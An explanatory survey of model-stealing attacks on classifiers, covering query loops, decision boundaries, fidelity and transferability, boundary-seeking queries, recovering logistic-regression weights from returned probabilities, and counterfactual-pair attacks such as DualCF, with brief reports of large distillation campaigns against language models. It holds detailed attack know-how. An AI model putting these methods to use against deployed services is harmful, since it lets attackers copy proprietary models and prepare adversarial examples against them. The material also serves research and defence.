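# Data augmentation for copying a classifier's decision boundary with few queries

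## How a classifier is copied through its answers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph of a road sign, for example, it returns "stop" or "speed limit 50". Companies often sell access to such models by the query and keep the models on their own servers, so a customer sees only the inputs and outputs. This access is enough for an attacker to copy the model by sending inputs, recording the answers and training a second model on them. Such an attack is called model stealing or, in many papers, model extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes it as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, and adds that the copy can then serve as a base for further attacks on the original.

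The classifier under attack is the victim model, and the copy is the substitute model. (Papers also call the victim the "target" or "oracle", and the substitute the "knockoff", "clone" or "student".) Researchers have tried such attacks on text classifiers, recommender systems and driving software, but most often on image classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. The large extraction campaigns reported in 2026 targeted language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three laboratories had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

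### The attack loop

Suppose the victim classifies photographs of road signs. The attacker starts with a pool of collected or synthesised images, sends some of them to the victim and records its answers. They then train the substitute on these images much as they would any classifier, using the victim's answers, including its mistakes, as labels. The partly trained substitute helps to choose the next images to send. The attacker queries the victim again, retrains the substitute, and repeats the process until they exhaust the query budget, the largest number of inputs they can send.

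*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers need fewer queries when they use earlier answers to design more informative later ones. The idea comes from active learning, in which a machine-learning model picks the samples that a human expert should label. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) explains that in model stealing, the victim model labels the samples instead of the expert. The substitute only has to accept the same inputs as the victim and return the same kind of output, so its internal design can differ. However, in several experiments covered by the 2023 survey, the substitute did better when it was at least as complex as the victim.

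Some attacks collect the victim's answers in a single round. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) simulates such an attack on a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had about 130,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and trained two substitutes on the victim's answers instead of the labels that came with the pictures. The larger substitute had the correct class among its five best guesses for 84.8% of test images. The same network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels reached 83.5%, so using the victim's answers gave a modest gain of 1.3 percentage points.

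How much an answer reveals depends on its form. A hard label names only the top class. A soft label gives a probability for every class, so an attacker can distinguish "stop, 0.99" from "stop, 0.51" and see that the second input nearly fell into another class. Real services can also return something in between, such as only the few highest probabilities. That restriction did not weaken the attack in the experiment of Jagielski and colleagues, where the same substitute reached 85.0% with the top five probabilities alone.

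Papers usually report an attack's query budget as the measure of how many queries it needs. The budgets in the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in 2025 run from under 10,000 to over a million. But a budget is an upper limit that the experimenters set, and the substitute may have stopped improving long before the attack reached it.

### The decision boundary

Write $f_k(x)$ for the score that the victim gives to class $k$ on input $x$. The victim's label is the class with the highest score,

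$$v(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x),$$

and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal:

$$B = \{\,x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) = \max_k f_k(x)\ \text{ for some } i \neq j\,\}.$$

With two classes the probabilities add up to 1, so the boundary lies where each is one half. Suppose a toy victim takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as input, and its probability of "stop" is $1/(1+e^{-t})$ with $t = 2x_1 + x_2 - 4$. The boundary is then the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$. The point (1, 2) is on this line, and (3, 2) is well inside the "stop" side, with a "stop" probability of about 0.98.

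A third class changes the picture more than one might expect. Let the raw scores be $x_1$ for class 1, $x_2$ for class 2 and a constant 0 for class 3. The boundary now consists of three half-lines that meet at the origin:

- between classes 1 and 2, the points where $x_1 = x_2$ and both are at least 0;
- between classes 1 and 3, the points where $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2$ is at most 0;
- between classes 2 and 3, the points where $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ is at most 0.

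At (−1, −1) classes 1 and 2 still tie, but class 3 has a higher score than either, so the point is not on the boundary. With three classes, a probability of one half no longer marks the boundary either. The softmax function, the usual way to turn raw scores into probabilities, preserves their order. It gives classes 1 and 2 about 0.42 each at (1, 1), and all three classes one third at the origin. An input with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is not on the boundary, because it clearly belongs to the first class.

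Nobody can draw this surface for real images, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the ImageNet experiment, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The substitute has its own boundary in the same space, and wherever the two boundaries differ, the two models label some inputs differently. Those inputs make up the disputed region, which would be empty if the copy were perfect.

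### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Researchers judge a substitute by three numbers. Let $s(x)$ be the substitute's label and $y$ the true one. Accuracy is the share of $N$ test inputs that the substitute labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the victim, right or wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) = v(x_i)].$$

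(The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a model changes its label. The attacker can make such examples using the substitute, whose internals they can inspect, and then try them on the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues (2023) define transferability using inputs that both models label correctly, each altered until the substitute's label changes. Transferability is the share of these altered inputs on which the victim's label also changes.

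Here is an invented test with ten pictures of cats and dogs. For each picture that both models originally labeled correctly, the last column gives the victim's label for the altered version.

| Input | True label | Victim | Substitute | Victim, altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat | dog | – |
| 4 | dog | dog | cat | – |
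| 5 | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 7 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 8 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 9 | cat | dog | cat | – |
| 10 | dog | cat | dog | – |

The substitute labels eight of the ten pictures correctly and gets pictures 3 and 4 wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. The victim is also 80% accurate, but it gets pictures 9 and 10 wrong. The two models disagree on four pictures, so fidelity is 60%. Three of the six altered pictures change the victim's label, so transferability is 50%. If the substitute had instead been wrong on 9 and 10, like the victim, its accuracy would still have been 80%, but its fidelity would have been 100%.

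Fidelity is practical for the attacker because measuring it requires only the victim's answers, not true labels. Transferability is the hardest of the three to compare between papers, because it depends on how the adversarial examples are made and how large a change is allowed. Larger changes transfer more easily, so a high score may reflect the size of the change more than the quality of the copy. In the 12 papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues collected for their 2025 study, the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

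### What the attacker wants from the copy

The attacker's motive determines which measure of the copy matters. Jagielski and colleagues, whose taxonomy is still the standard one, distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a useful model without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack on the victim.

An attacker who plans a rival service wants *task accuracy extraction*, which means building a substitute that is right as often as possible on the true task. This is the easiest goal in the taxonomy. The substitute doesn't need to copy the victim's mistakes, and it is a better product if it avoids them.

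Reconnaissance calls for *fidelity extraction*, in which the attacker picks a distribution of inputs and maximises the probability that the copy and the victim agree on inputs drawn from it. The right distribution depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to find out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data needs agreement on natural inputs, including outliers. One who wants to use the copy to craft adversarial examples needs agreement on slightly altered inputs, many of them near the boundary. Transferability directly measures how well a copy serves this second purpose. Every real victim makes errors, and a faithful copy has to reproduce them, so accuracy and fidelity eventually conflict.

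An attacker who wants an exact copy needs *functionally equivalent extraction*, which produces a substitute that matches the victim's output on every possible input, including inputs that resemble nothing in the task. Even this does not recover the victim's exact weights. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues study, multiplying the weights leading into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights leading out of it by the same constant changes no output, so queries alone cannot distinguish the original network from the rescaled one.

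Training a substitute will not normally achieve full fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, yet in the worst case two of the models agreed on only 92% of test images. Even with both sources of randomness fixed, tiny irregularities in the graphics processors limited agreement to about 95%. So even an attacker with the victim's own training set would fall short of full fidelity on this task. The exact ceiling will differ for other data and networks, but a fidelity in the low nineties may already be close to the most that retraining can achieve, so the remaining disagreement is not necessarily a failure of the queries.

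### Where the queries come from

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues sorts an attacker's inputs into four kinds. *Original data* is the victim model's training data. *Problem-domain data* suits the same task but comes from another source, such as someone else's photographs of the same signs when the victim is a road-sign classifier. *Surrogate data*, which the survey calls non-problem-domain data, is public material of the same general type but not collected for this task, such as holiday pictures. *Artificial data* includes random noise, the output of image generators, and images that an optimisation procedure builds from scratch.

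The first three run from the strongest position to the weakest. Artificial data has no fixed place in that order, because its worth depends on how the attacker makes it. Papers also draw the lines between these categories differently. If an experimenter trains the victim on half of a dataset and gives the other half to the attacker, some papers call the second half original data and others call it problem-domain data. The term "data-free" is used even more loosely. In the strict sense, which applies from here on, a data-free attack uses only synthetic queries and no real samples at any stage. The 2025 study counts an attack as data-free whenever the substitute never trains on real data, even if the generator that produces the queries was trained on a large collection of real photographs.

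An attacker with only a small seed set of real samples needs more, and the obvious way to get them is data augmentation. In ordinary training, this means flipping, shifting or cropping a labelled picture and reusing its label. A stop sign shifted a few pixels to the left is still a stop sign, so the new sample needs no new query. When the goal is to steal a classifier, the attacker mostly alters the picture so that the victim's label for it is uncertain, and then has to query the victim to get that label. If an attacker makes ten variants of each of 100 seed images, ordinary augmentation needs 100 queries, one per seed, while augmentation for stealing needs 1,100 because the attacker must query every variant too.

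One exception, described in the 2023 survey, is an attack by Shi and colleagues that queried the victim with a small number of samples, trained a generator on the labelled results and used the generator to supply more training data for the substitute. Saving queries this way can introduce errors, because a reused label is the one the victim should give, which may differ from the one it would give. If the victim changes its label when a sign shifts to the left, for example, the substitute learns the wrong label for the shifted image, where a faithful copy would have to reproduce the victim's quirk.

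Synthetic queries, whatever their source, have to meet two demands. The first is similarity to the data for which the owner built the victim, because users and most fidelity tests will compare the two models on such data. The second is query efficiency, meaning that each input should reveal as much as possible about where the victim switches from one class to another. Queries cost money, services cap them, and long runs of odd ones may expose the attacker. The two demands conflict. A typical photograph of a stop sign closely resembles the owner's data, but it lies far from the boundary, so its label is predictable and reveals little. A pattern of coloured noise can lie exactly on the boundary, but in a part of the input space that contains no photographs.

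## Why samples near a class centre locate the boundary only roughly

*Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) argues that a substitute trained only on typical samples, which the victim labels with high confidence, can easily put its boundary in the wrong place. *CITED* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers of graph data, relies on this common idea when it assumes that attackers prefer queries near the boundary, where they learn most, while ordinary users mostly send inputs on which the model is confident. The argument for this idea depends on hard labels, and its conclusion matters much more for some goals than for others.

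After some queries, an attacker who receives only hard labels still faces many possible boundaries, namely all those that fit every answer so far. Another query helps only if its answer rules some of them out. Two candidate boundaries assign different labels only to inputs that lie between them, so if an input lies on the same side of every remaining candidate, the attacker can already predict its label and the answer eliminates nothing. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) states this exactly for inputs on a number line, where all thresholds between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ agree on every point below $w_{\min}$ and on every point from $w_{\max}$ upwards.

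Most samples of a class lie near its centre, and few lie in the space between classes. After a few labelled samples of each class, the remaining candidate boundaries all run through that sparse space, and a typical new sample falls outside it.

Learning theory has a name for the inputs that can still help. Let $V$ be the set of candidate classifiers that fit all the answers so far. The region of disagreement is

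$$\text{DIS}(V) = \{\,x : h(x) \neq h'(x)\ \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\,\}.$$

The attacker learns from a random sample only if it lands in $\text{DIS}(V)$, and each useful answer shrinks that region, so random sampling becomes less efficient as the attack proceeds. A basic algorithm in *Activized Learning* (2011) avoids this by using one batch of labels to shrink $V$ and then requesting labels only for points inside $\text{DIS}(V)$.

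### A boundary on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, and samples from two equally likely classes, "left" and "right", follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2. The victim switches from "left" to "right" at 0. The attacker sends the victim random samples from this data and receives hard labels. The attacker then knows that the boundary lies in the bracket, the interval between the highest point labelled "left" and the lowest point labelled "right".

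How fast the bracket narrows depends on how densely the data covers the neighbourhood of 0. If both bell curves have standard deviation $\sigma$, the density there is

$$p(0) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. After $n$ random queries, the nearest sample on each side of 0 is on average about $1/(n\,p(0))$ away, so the expected width of the bracket is about $2/(n\,p(0))$.

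With a spread of 1, the density at 0 is 0.054, and about 2.8% of random queries fall within 0.25 of the boundary. To narrow the expected bracket to 0.0625, the attacker needs $2/(0.0625 \times 0.054) \approx 590$ queries.

Halving the spread to 0.5 puts the boundary four standard deviations from each centre instead of two, and the density there falls by a factor of about 200, to 0.000268. Only about one random query in 4,400 falls within 0.25 of the boundary, and the same formula gives about 120,000 queries for the same bracket. The formula treats the density as constant across the bracket, but it rises on both sides of 0. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 114,000 and barely changes the earlier estimate for a spread of 1. The classes are easier to classify with the smaller spread because they barely overlap, but the boundary is much harder to locate from typical samples.

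An attacker who can choose the inputs does far better by bisection, which means always querying the midpoint of the current bracket. They first send the two centres, −2 and 2, and get the labels "left" and "right". Six more queries are enough, if the victim labels 0 itself as "right":

| Query | Input | Label | Bracket afterwards | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | −2 to 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | left | −1 to 0 | 1 |
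| 3 | −0.5 | left | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | left | −0.25 to 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.125 | left | −0.125 to 0 | 0.125 |
| 6 | −0.0625 | left | −0.0625 to 0 | 0.0625 |

The first midpoint is exactly on the boundary, but the attacker can't tell this from a hard label. Each midpoint query halves the remaining interval, whichever label it returns. The spread of the data doesn't affect this, so eight queries in total replace 590 in one case and 120,000 in the other.

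The attacker has two separate advantages. The first is the freedom to make up inputs. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that an attacker can query any input, including ones that would never occur in the data. An attacker who scattered queries evenly between −2 and 2, without looking at the answers, would need only about 128 for the same bracket. The second advantage is choosing each query based on earlier answers. An attacker who owned 120,000 real samples in the spread-0.5 case could sort them and find where the label changes in at most 17 queries, but would still need the samples.

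Bisection can locate the whole boundary on a line, because the boundary there is a single point. For images the boundary is a surface, and a bisection between two photographs finds only one point on it. The midpoints are also blends of two photographs, so the method gains efficiency but its inputs are somewhat less similar to real data.

### When a misplaced boundary matters

One objection is that an error in a region with almost no data does almost no harm. In the spread-0.5 example, if the substitute switches class at 0.5 instead of 0, the two models disagree only on inputs between 0 and 0.5. These make up about 0.07% of the data, so a fidelity test with 10,000 samples would show about seven disagreements. With a spread of 1, the same error would make the models disagree on about 3% of the data.

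The objection holds however the data is distributed along the line. The bracket left by $n$ random queries contains on average about $2/n$ of the data, so after 100 queries only about 2% of natural inputs are still in doubt. Where random samples are scarce, natural inputs are scarce too, so the copy makes few mistakes there. That is good enough for an attacker who wants a rival product or high fidelity on ordinary inputs, and boundary queries may be a poor use of such an attacker's query budget.

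A roughly located boundary is not good enough for making adversarial examples. Take the substitute that switches labels at 0.5, while the victim switches at 0, and the two agree on 99.93% of the data. If the attacker lowers an input from 2 until the substitute's label changes, just below 0.5, the victim still labels it "right" and the attack fails. If they raise an input from −2 until the substitute's label changes at 0.5, the attack works because the victim's label already changed at 0. If half of the attacks start on each side, transferability is 50%, although fidelity is almost perfect. The attacker could fix the failures by pushing every input at least 0.5 further than the substitute requires, but larger changes are easier to notice in images.

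Biton Dor and Mirsky also consider accuracy a poor guide for this purpose, because many different boundaries achieve the same score. Their attack searches for inputs on which the victim model's predictions are uncertain. Its transferred adversarial examples succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the closest competitor. That fits the argument, but the attacks also differ in ways other than where they sample, so the location of the queries may not account for the whole gain.

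The error also matters for functionally equivalent extraction, which by definition requires the substitute to match the original classifier on every input. A substitute that switches at 0.5 is wrong on every input between 0 and 0.5, so it fails this requirement however rarely such inputs occur.

### When probabilities reveal the boundary from afar

The argument assumed hard labels. With soft labels it can fail completely, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed for logistic regression. This is a simple two-class model that weights each of its $d$ input numbers, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability:

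$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}.$$

Taking the log-odds of both sides removes the curve:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

The attacker knows $x$ and receives $p(x)$, so each query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $\beta$. Any $d+1$ queries determine these $d+1$ unknowns, whether or not they are near the boundary, as long as the inputs are in general position. With two input numbers, for example, the three inputs must not lie on one line.

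The toy road-sign victim from the previous section has the boundary $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$. An attacker who does not know this sends three inputs from deep inside the "stop" region:

- (3, 2), with probability 0.98201 and log-odds 4;
- (4, 2), with probability 0.99753 and log-odds 6;
- (3, 3), with probability 0.99331 and log-odds 5.

Raising $x_1$ by one adds 2 to the log-odds, and raising $x_2$ by one adds 1, so the weights are 2 and 1. The constant is therefore $4 - 6 - 2 = -4$. The attacker has recovered the whole boundary without seeing an input from the other class. Hard labels would have been "stop" for all three inputs, which is not enough to determine the boundary.

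On real two-class datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 such queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies matched the victims on every input they tested. The method also worked for logistic models with more than two classes, although the attacker then has to use numerical optimisation because the equations have no direct solution.

Logistic regression is so easy to copy because the same few parameters determine its output everywhere, so a slope measured near a class centre is also the slope at the boundary. This is not true of a neural network, whose response can bend anywhere between the centre and the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues extended equation solving to small networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, but the number of queries needed grew with the number of unknowns. For a network with 2,225 parameters, one query per parameter gave 98.7% agreement on test data, and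 five per parameter gave 99.96%. At the same rate, a classifier with ten million parameters would take tens of millions of queries, and the optimisation can settle on a wrong solution.

Rounding also makes soft labels less helpful near a class centre. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) describe in *DualCF* how neural networks become overconfident in training, so that the probability rises steeply close to the boundary and then flattens out. Most typical samples therefore have probabilities close to 1 and differ in the later decimals, which rounding removes first. A reported probability of 0.50 fixes the log-odds to within about 0.02, while a reported 0.99 only places them between about 4.2 and 5.3. If the toy victim rounded to two decimals, its output for (4, 2) would be 1.00, which has no finite log-odds.

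When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of multi-class logistic models to four or five decimals, the attack was as successful as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used labels alone. So a boundary can be easy to find from typical samples if the victim returns probabilities and has a simple form that the attacker knows. For the flexible image classifiers that most of this research targets, probabilities help, but the location of the queries still matters.

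### Seeking the boundary with labels alone

Tramèr and colleagues also ran attacks without probabilities, which tested the original argument directly. They compared three ways of choosing queries. The first drew inputs uniformly at random from the whole input space. The second used line searches, which work like the bisection above, to find points near the victim's boundary. The third, adaptive retraining, trained a substitute in several rounds and each time queried the inputs on which the current substitute was least certain.

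For two-class linear models, both boundary-seeking methods clearly beat random inputs. Adaptive retraining reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. An older method by Lowd and Meek, which recovers a linear boundary by systematic line searches, was more efficient at large budgets but needed about 2,050 queries on average to work well. That is about 50 times as many as equation solving needs when the probabilities are available, so losing the probabilities added far more queries than any choice of queries could save.

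With more than two classes, adaptive retraining was still the best method, but line searches were no better than random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that dividing the searches among several boundaries left too few for each. In the same experiment, all three kinds of substitute made fewer errors on test data than on uniformly random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the test samples lie far from the boundaries on average.

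The results for neural networks support the theory less well. At the budgets tested, neither line searches nor adaptive retraining gained much over random inputs. With an average of 108,200 queries per model, agreement was 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on random inputs. The networks were small and the data mostly tabular, so this result may not carry over to image classifiers. The random inputs were also scattered over the whole space, so they included many more points near a boundary than typical samples do. Still, the result shows that aiming for the boundary does not always help when the boundary is curved and the attacker has to find many parts of it.

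*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) is more sceptical. It notes that research on active learning usually reports smaller savings than research on model stealing, and suggests that much of the reported success comes from data the attackers already hold. If so, we can learn little about the value of well-placed queries from experiments that give the attacker a large pool of realistic images. That value is better measured in attacks that start with almost no data.

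### The disputed region

An attacker copying a neural network cannot list all the boundaries that fit the answers so far. They have one substitute model, and they would most like to find an input in what Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) call the disputed area in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*.

The disputed region is smaller than the region of disagreement, and the attacker cannot see it. Suppose that on the line above the victim has labelled −0.3 "left" and 0.5 "right", and the attacker has placed the substitute's boundary midway, at 0.1. The attacker knows only that the victim's boundary lies between −0.3 and 0.5. It is actually at 0, so the disputed region runs only from 0 to 0.1, but finding that region takes further queries. A query at 0.05 exposes a mistake. A query at 0.3 confirms the substitute's label but still narrows the range of possible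 boundaries. A query at 2 neither exposes a mistake nor narrows the range.

Since the attacker has the substitute, they can find its boundary without querying the victim, and inputs near it are good ones to query. Wherever the two models' boundaries do not coincide, the victim gives the same label on both sides of the substitute's boundary. With two classes, the substitute must then be wrong on one side, so the two models disagree on about half of the inputs very close to its boundary. As the substitute improves, the region where they disagree shrinks towards its boundary, and queries have to be closer to that boundary to find the remaining errors.

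Many data-free attacks have done the opposite. They train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, by asking it for an image of a chosen class $y$ and using the substitute to judge the result. If $q_y(x)$ is the substitute's probability for class $y$, the generator learns to minimise the classification loss

$$L(x) = -\ln q_y(x).$$

This loss is smallest for inputs that the substitute assigns to class $y$ with complete confidence. Pei and colleagues argue that the victim will usually give such inputs the same label, so querying them reveals no difference between the models.

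Suppose the victim switches at 0 as before, but the substitute switches at 0.5, with a "right" probability of $1/(1+e^{-4(x-0.5)})$. Between 0 and 0.5, the substitute's label is "left" and the victim's is "right". When the generator is trained to produce a "left" input, the loss at 0.25, inside this disputed region, is 0.31, because the substitute's probability for "left" is 0.73. At −2, the centre of the class, the loss is about 0.00005. Training therefore drives the generator away from the inputs that would expose the substitute's error.

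The confident inputs also change the substitute little once the victim has labelled them. In ordinary training, an example shifts the substitute's log-odds in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. For a "right" input at 2, the gap is 0.0025. The victim also labels the disputed input at 0.25 "right", but the substitute gives that label only a 27% chance, so the gap is 0.73 and the effect is about 300 times as large.

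The problem gets worse as the attack goes on. An untrained substitute is often confidently wrong, so at first even samples it classifies confidently fall where it disagrees with the target. Later, when the two models disagree almost only near the boundary, a generator trained on this loss produces inputs whose labels the substitute can already predict. Pei and colleagues therefore add terms to the loss that draw the generated inputs towards the substitute's boundary and spread them along it.

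### Pairs with only one point near the boundary

Even inputs near the boundary can cause the substitute model to learn it inaccurately if they all lie on one side. Wang and colleagues found this problem in attacks on services that return counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the user's input, changed as little as possible, that receives a different label. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their salary had been 500 higher. These explanations help the attacker because the changed input normally lies just across the victim's boundary.

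An earlier attack trained the substitute on both the original query and its counterfactual. These two points are usually at very different distances from the boundary, but training tends to place a classifier's boundary about midway between examples of opposite classes, because this separates them most confidently. If the attacker queries −2 and the service returns a counterfactual at 0.1, the substitute will switch class near −0.95, although the victim switches at 0. If the attacker had queried 3 and received −0.1, the substitute would switch near 1.45. Wang and colleagues call this decision boundary shift. The copied boundary is in the wrong place, and its position changes with the query the attacker sends.

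More queries reduce the shift. An attacker who sends both −2 and 3 receives the counterfactuals 0.1 and −0.1, which lie close to the boundary on either side and have their midpoint at 0. Two queries can be enough on a line, but in more dimensions the attacker needs close pairs along the whole surface, and random queries produce them slowly. The service could require a higher probability for its counterfactuals to move them further from the boundary, but Wang and colleagues found that they stay close even then, because an overconfident network reaches high probabilities within a short distance.

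In DualCF, the attacker avoids the shift by sending a query, receiving its counterfactual, and then sending that counterfactual as a new query. The second counterfactual lies just across the boundary, on the original query's side. The substitute trains on the two counterfactuals, which have opposite labels and are about equally far from the boundary. In the example, they are at 0.1 and −0.1, whatever the first query was. This method requires two calls to the service for each starting sample instead of one.

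For a linear victim, one such pair determines the entire boundary. Suppose the attacker sends (3, 3) to the toy road-sign model. The nearest input with the other label might be (0.8, 1.9), and the counterfactual of that point might be (1.2, 2.1). Their midpoint, (1, 2), lies on the boundary, and their difference, (0.4, 0.2), is perpendicular to it, so the boundary is $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$. Wang and colleagues prove this for linear models in general but could not extend the proof to nonlinear ones.

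Tests of DualCF used small neural networks, two artificial datasets and three real ones about credit and house prices, with results averaged over 100 runs. With few queries, substitutes trained with DualCF agreed with the victim more often than those from attacks that used the original queries alone or paired them with a single counterfactual, and the results generally varied less from run to run. The gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. A variant that put the original, distant queries back into the training set did slightly better, so distant samples are mildly useful once the substitute also has close examples on both sides of the boundary.

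## Query efficiency and what a boundary costs in labels

Whether an attack such as DualCF is worth its extra queries depends on its query efficiency, the fidelity it gains per query. If $F(n)$ is the substitute's fidelity after $n$ queries, the average efficiency is

$$E(n) = \frac{F(n)-F(0)}{n}.$$

This figure changes a great deal during a single attack. In one experiment in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, the attacker held part of the victim's training data from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The substitute reached 79.2% accuracy with a tenth of the training data and 92.1% with half of it, against 95.5% for the victim. Guessing would give 10%, so the first tenth added 69 percentage points, while the next four tenths added about three each on average. The experiment measured accuracy, but fidelity also has a ceiling and must eventually flatten out. An attack that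 stops early therefore tends to look efficient, so a fair comparison holds either the number of queries or the fidelity constant.

### The measures in use

Most papers fix a query budget and compare the fidelity or accuracy that each attack reaches. This is easy to read, but the ranking may change at another budget, and the comparison is fair only if the attackers start with the same knowledge. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 combinations of the attacker's data, the form of the victim's answers, and whether the two models share an architecture. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers on image classifiers, and a quarter contain none. So most published attacks can be fairly compared with only a few others.

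In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber proposed dividing the number of queries by the number of parameters in the victim, to try to account for how hard the victim is to copy. This measure suits equation solving but gives odd results for image classifiers. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues sent 30,000 queries to ResNet-34, a standard image network with roughly 21 million parameters, and reached 83% fidelity on CIFAR-10. That is 0.0014 queries per parameter, about 700 times fewer than the one per parameter that Tramèr and colleagues used on their small networks. But the measure doesn't account for the higher fidelity of the copies of the small networks, which agreed with their victims on 98.7% of test data, or for the more than a million labelled photographs that the substitutes in *Army of Thieves* had learned from before the attack began.

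A third measure is the number of queries per sample in the victim's training set. A ratio below 1 means the attacker needs fewer labels than the owner did. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks with real images mostly used between 0.01 and 1 queries per training sample, while data-free attacks need more than 100 on average. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, that average would mean over five million queries. The ratio depends on how much data the owner collected, and it is hard to interpret without the substitute's fidelity. The data-free attack by Pei and colleagues used 0.6 queries per CIFAR-10 training picture, but its substitute labelled only 43.9% of test pictures correctly.

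All three measures need a number of queries, and papers differ in what they count. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the *number of queries* an attack needs before its substitute stops improving from the *query budget*, which is the limit set by outside constraints such as price, service limits or monitoring. An attack is practical if the number fits within the budget. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably. The count should also include queries used only to validate the substitute.

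Realistic query budgets may be far smaller than those in most experiments. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all, and some of the others allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. But unlimited access was the second most common answer. Most experiments in the review used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and few used under 1,000.

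*Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates that a commercial service would label all of CIFAR-10 for $2,000 to $2,400. At the higher price, an attacker who sends 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each one costs less than $0.00012, while one who needs only 3,000 real pictures could pay up to $0.80 per query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per query and Microsoft's as $0.0005, so 20 million queries would have cost $2,000 at Amazon and $10,000 at Microsoft. The calculation leaves out computing costs, and CIFAR-10 is cheap to label. Medical images, for example, cost much more.

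### Random and chosen queries on a linear boundary

Chandrasekaran and colleagues relate these query counts to active learning. Some active-learning algorithms can invent any input and ask for its label, which is called *query synthesis*. An attacker can run such an algorithm with the victim as the labeller, so any bound on the number of labels it needs also bounds the number of queries in the attack. A classifier will label any input, including invented ones that human labellers may not know how to label.

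The theory is most complete for linear separators, which split a $d$-dimensional input space with a flat boundary:

$$f_w(x) = \operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x), \qquad \lVert w \rVert = 1.$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the error the attacker will tolerate. A learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels if the samples are random and about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if it can choose them, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. The table gives both counts for $d = 64$, using base-2 logarithms.

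| Tolerated error | Random: $d/\varepsilon$ | Chosen: $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 640 | 213 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6,400 | 425 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 64,000 | 638 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 640,000 | 850 | 753 |

Halving the tolerated error doubles the number of random samples needed but adds only 64 chosen ones. Bisection has the same advantage on a line. In more dimensions, the algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested keeps an approximate description of all the separators that fit the answers so far and constructs an input whose answer will shrink this set quickly. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 input numbers, it needed 900 queries, which cost $0.09, to reduce the error to 0.0001. That is close to the 850 in the table, although the table's figure is a bound without constants and can only indicate the order of magnitude.

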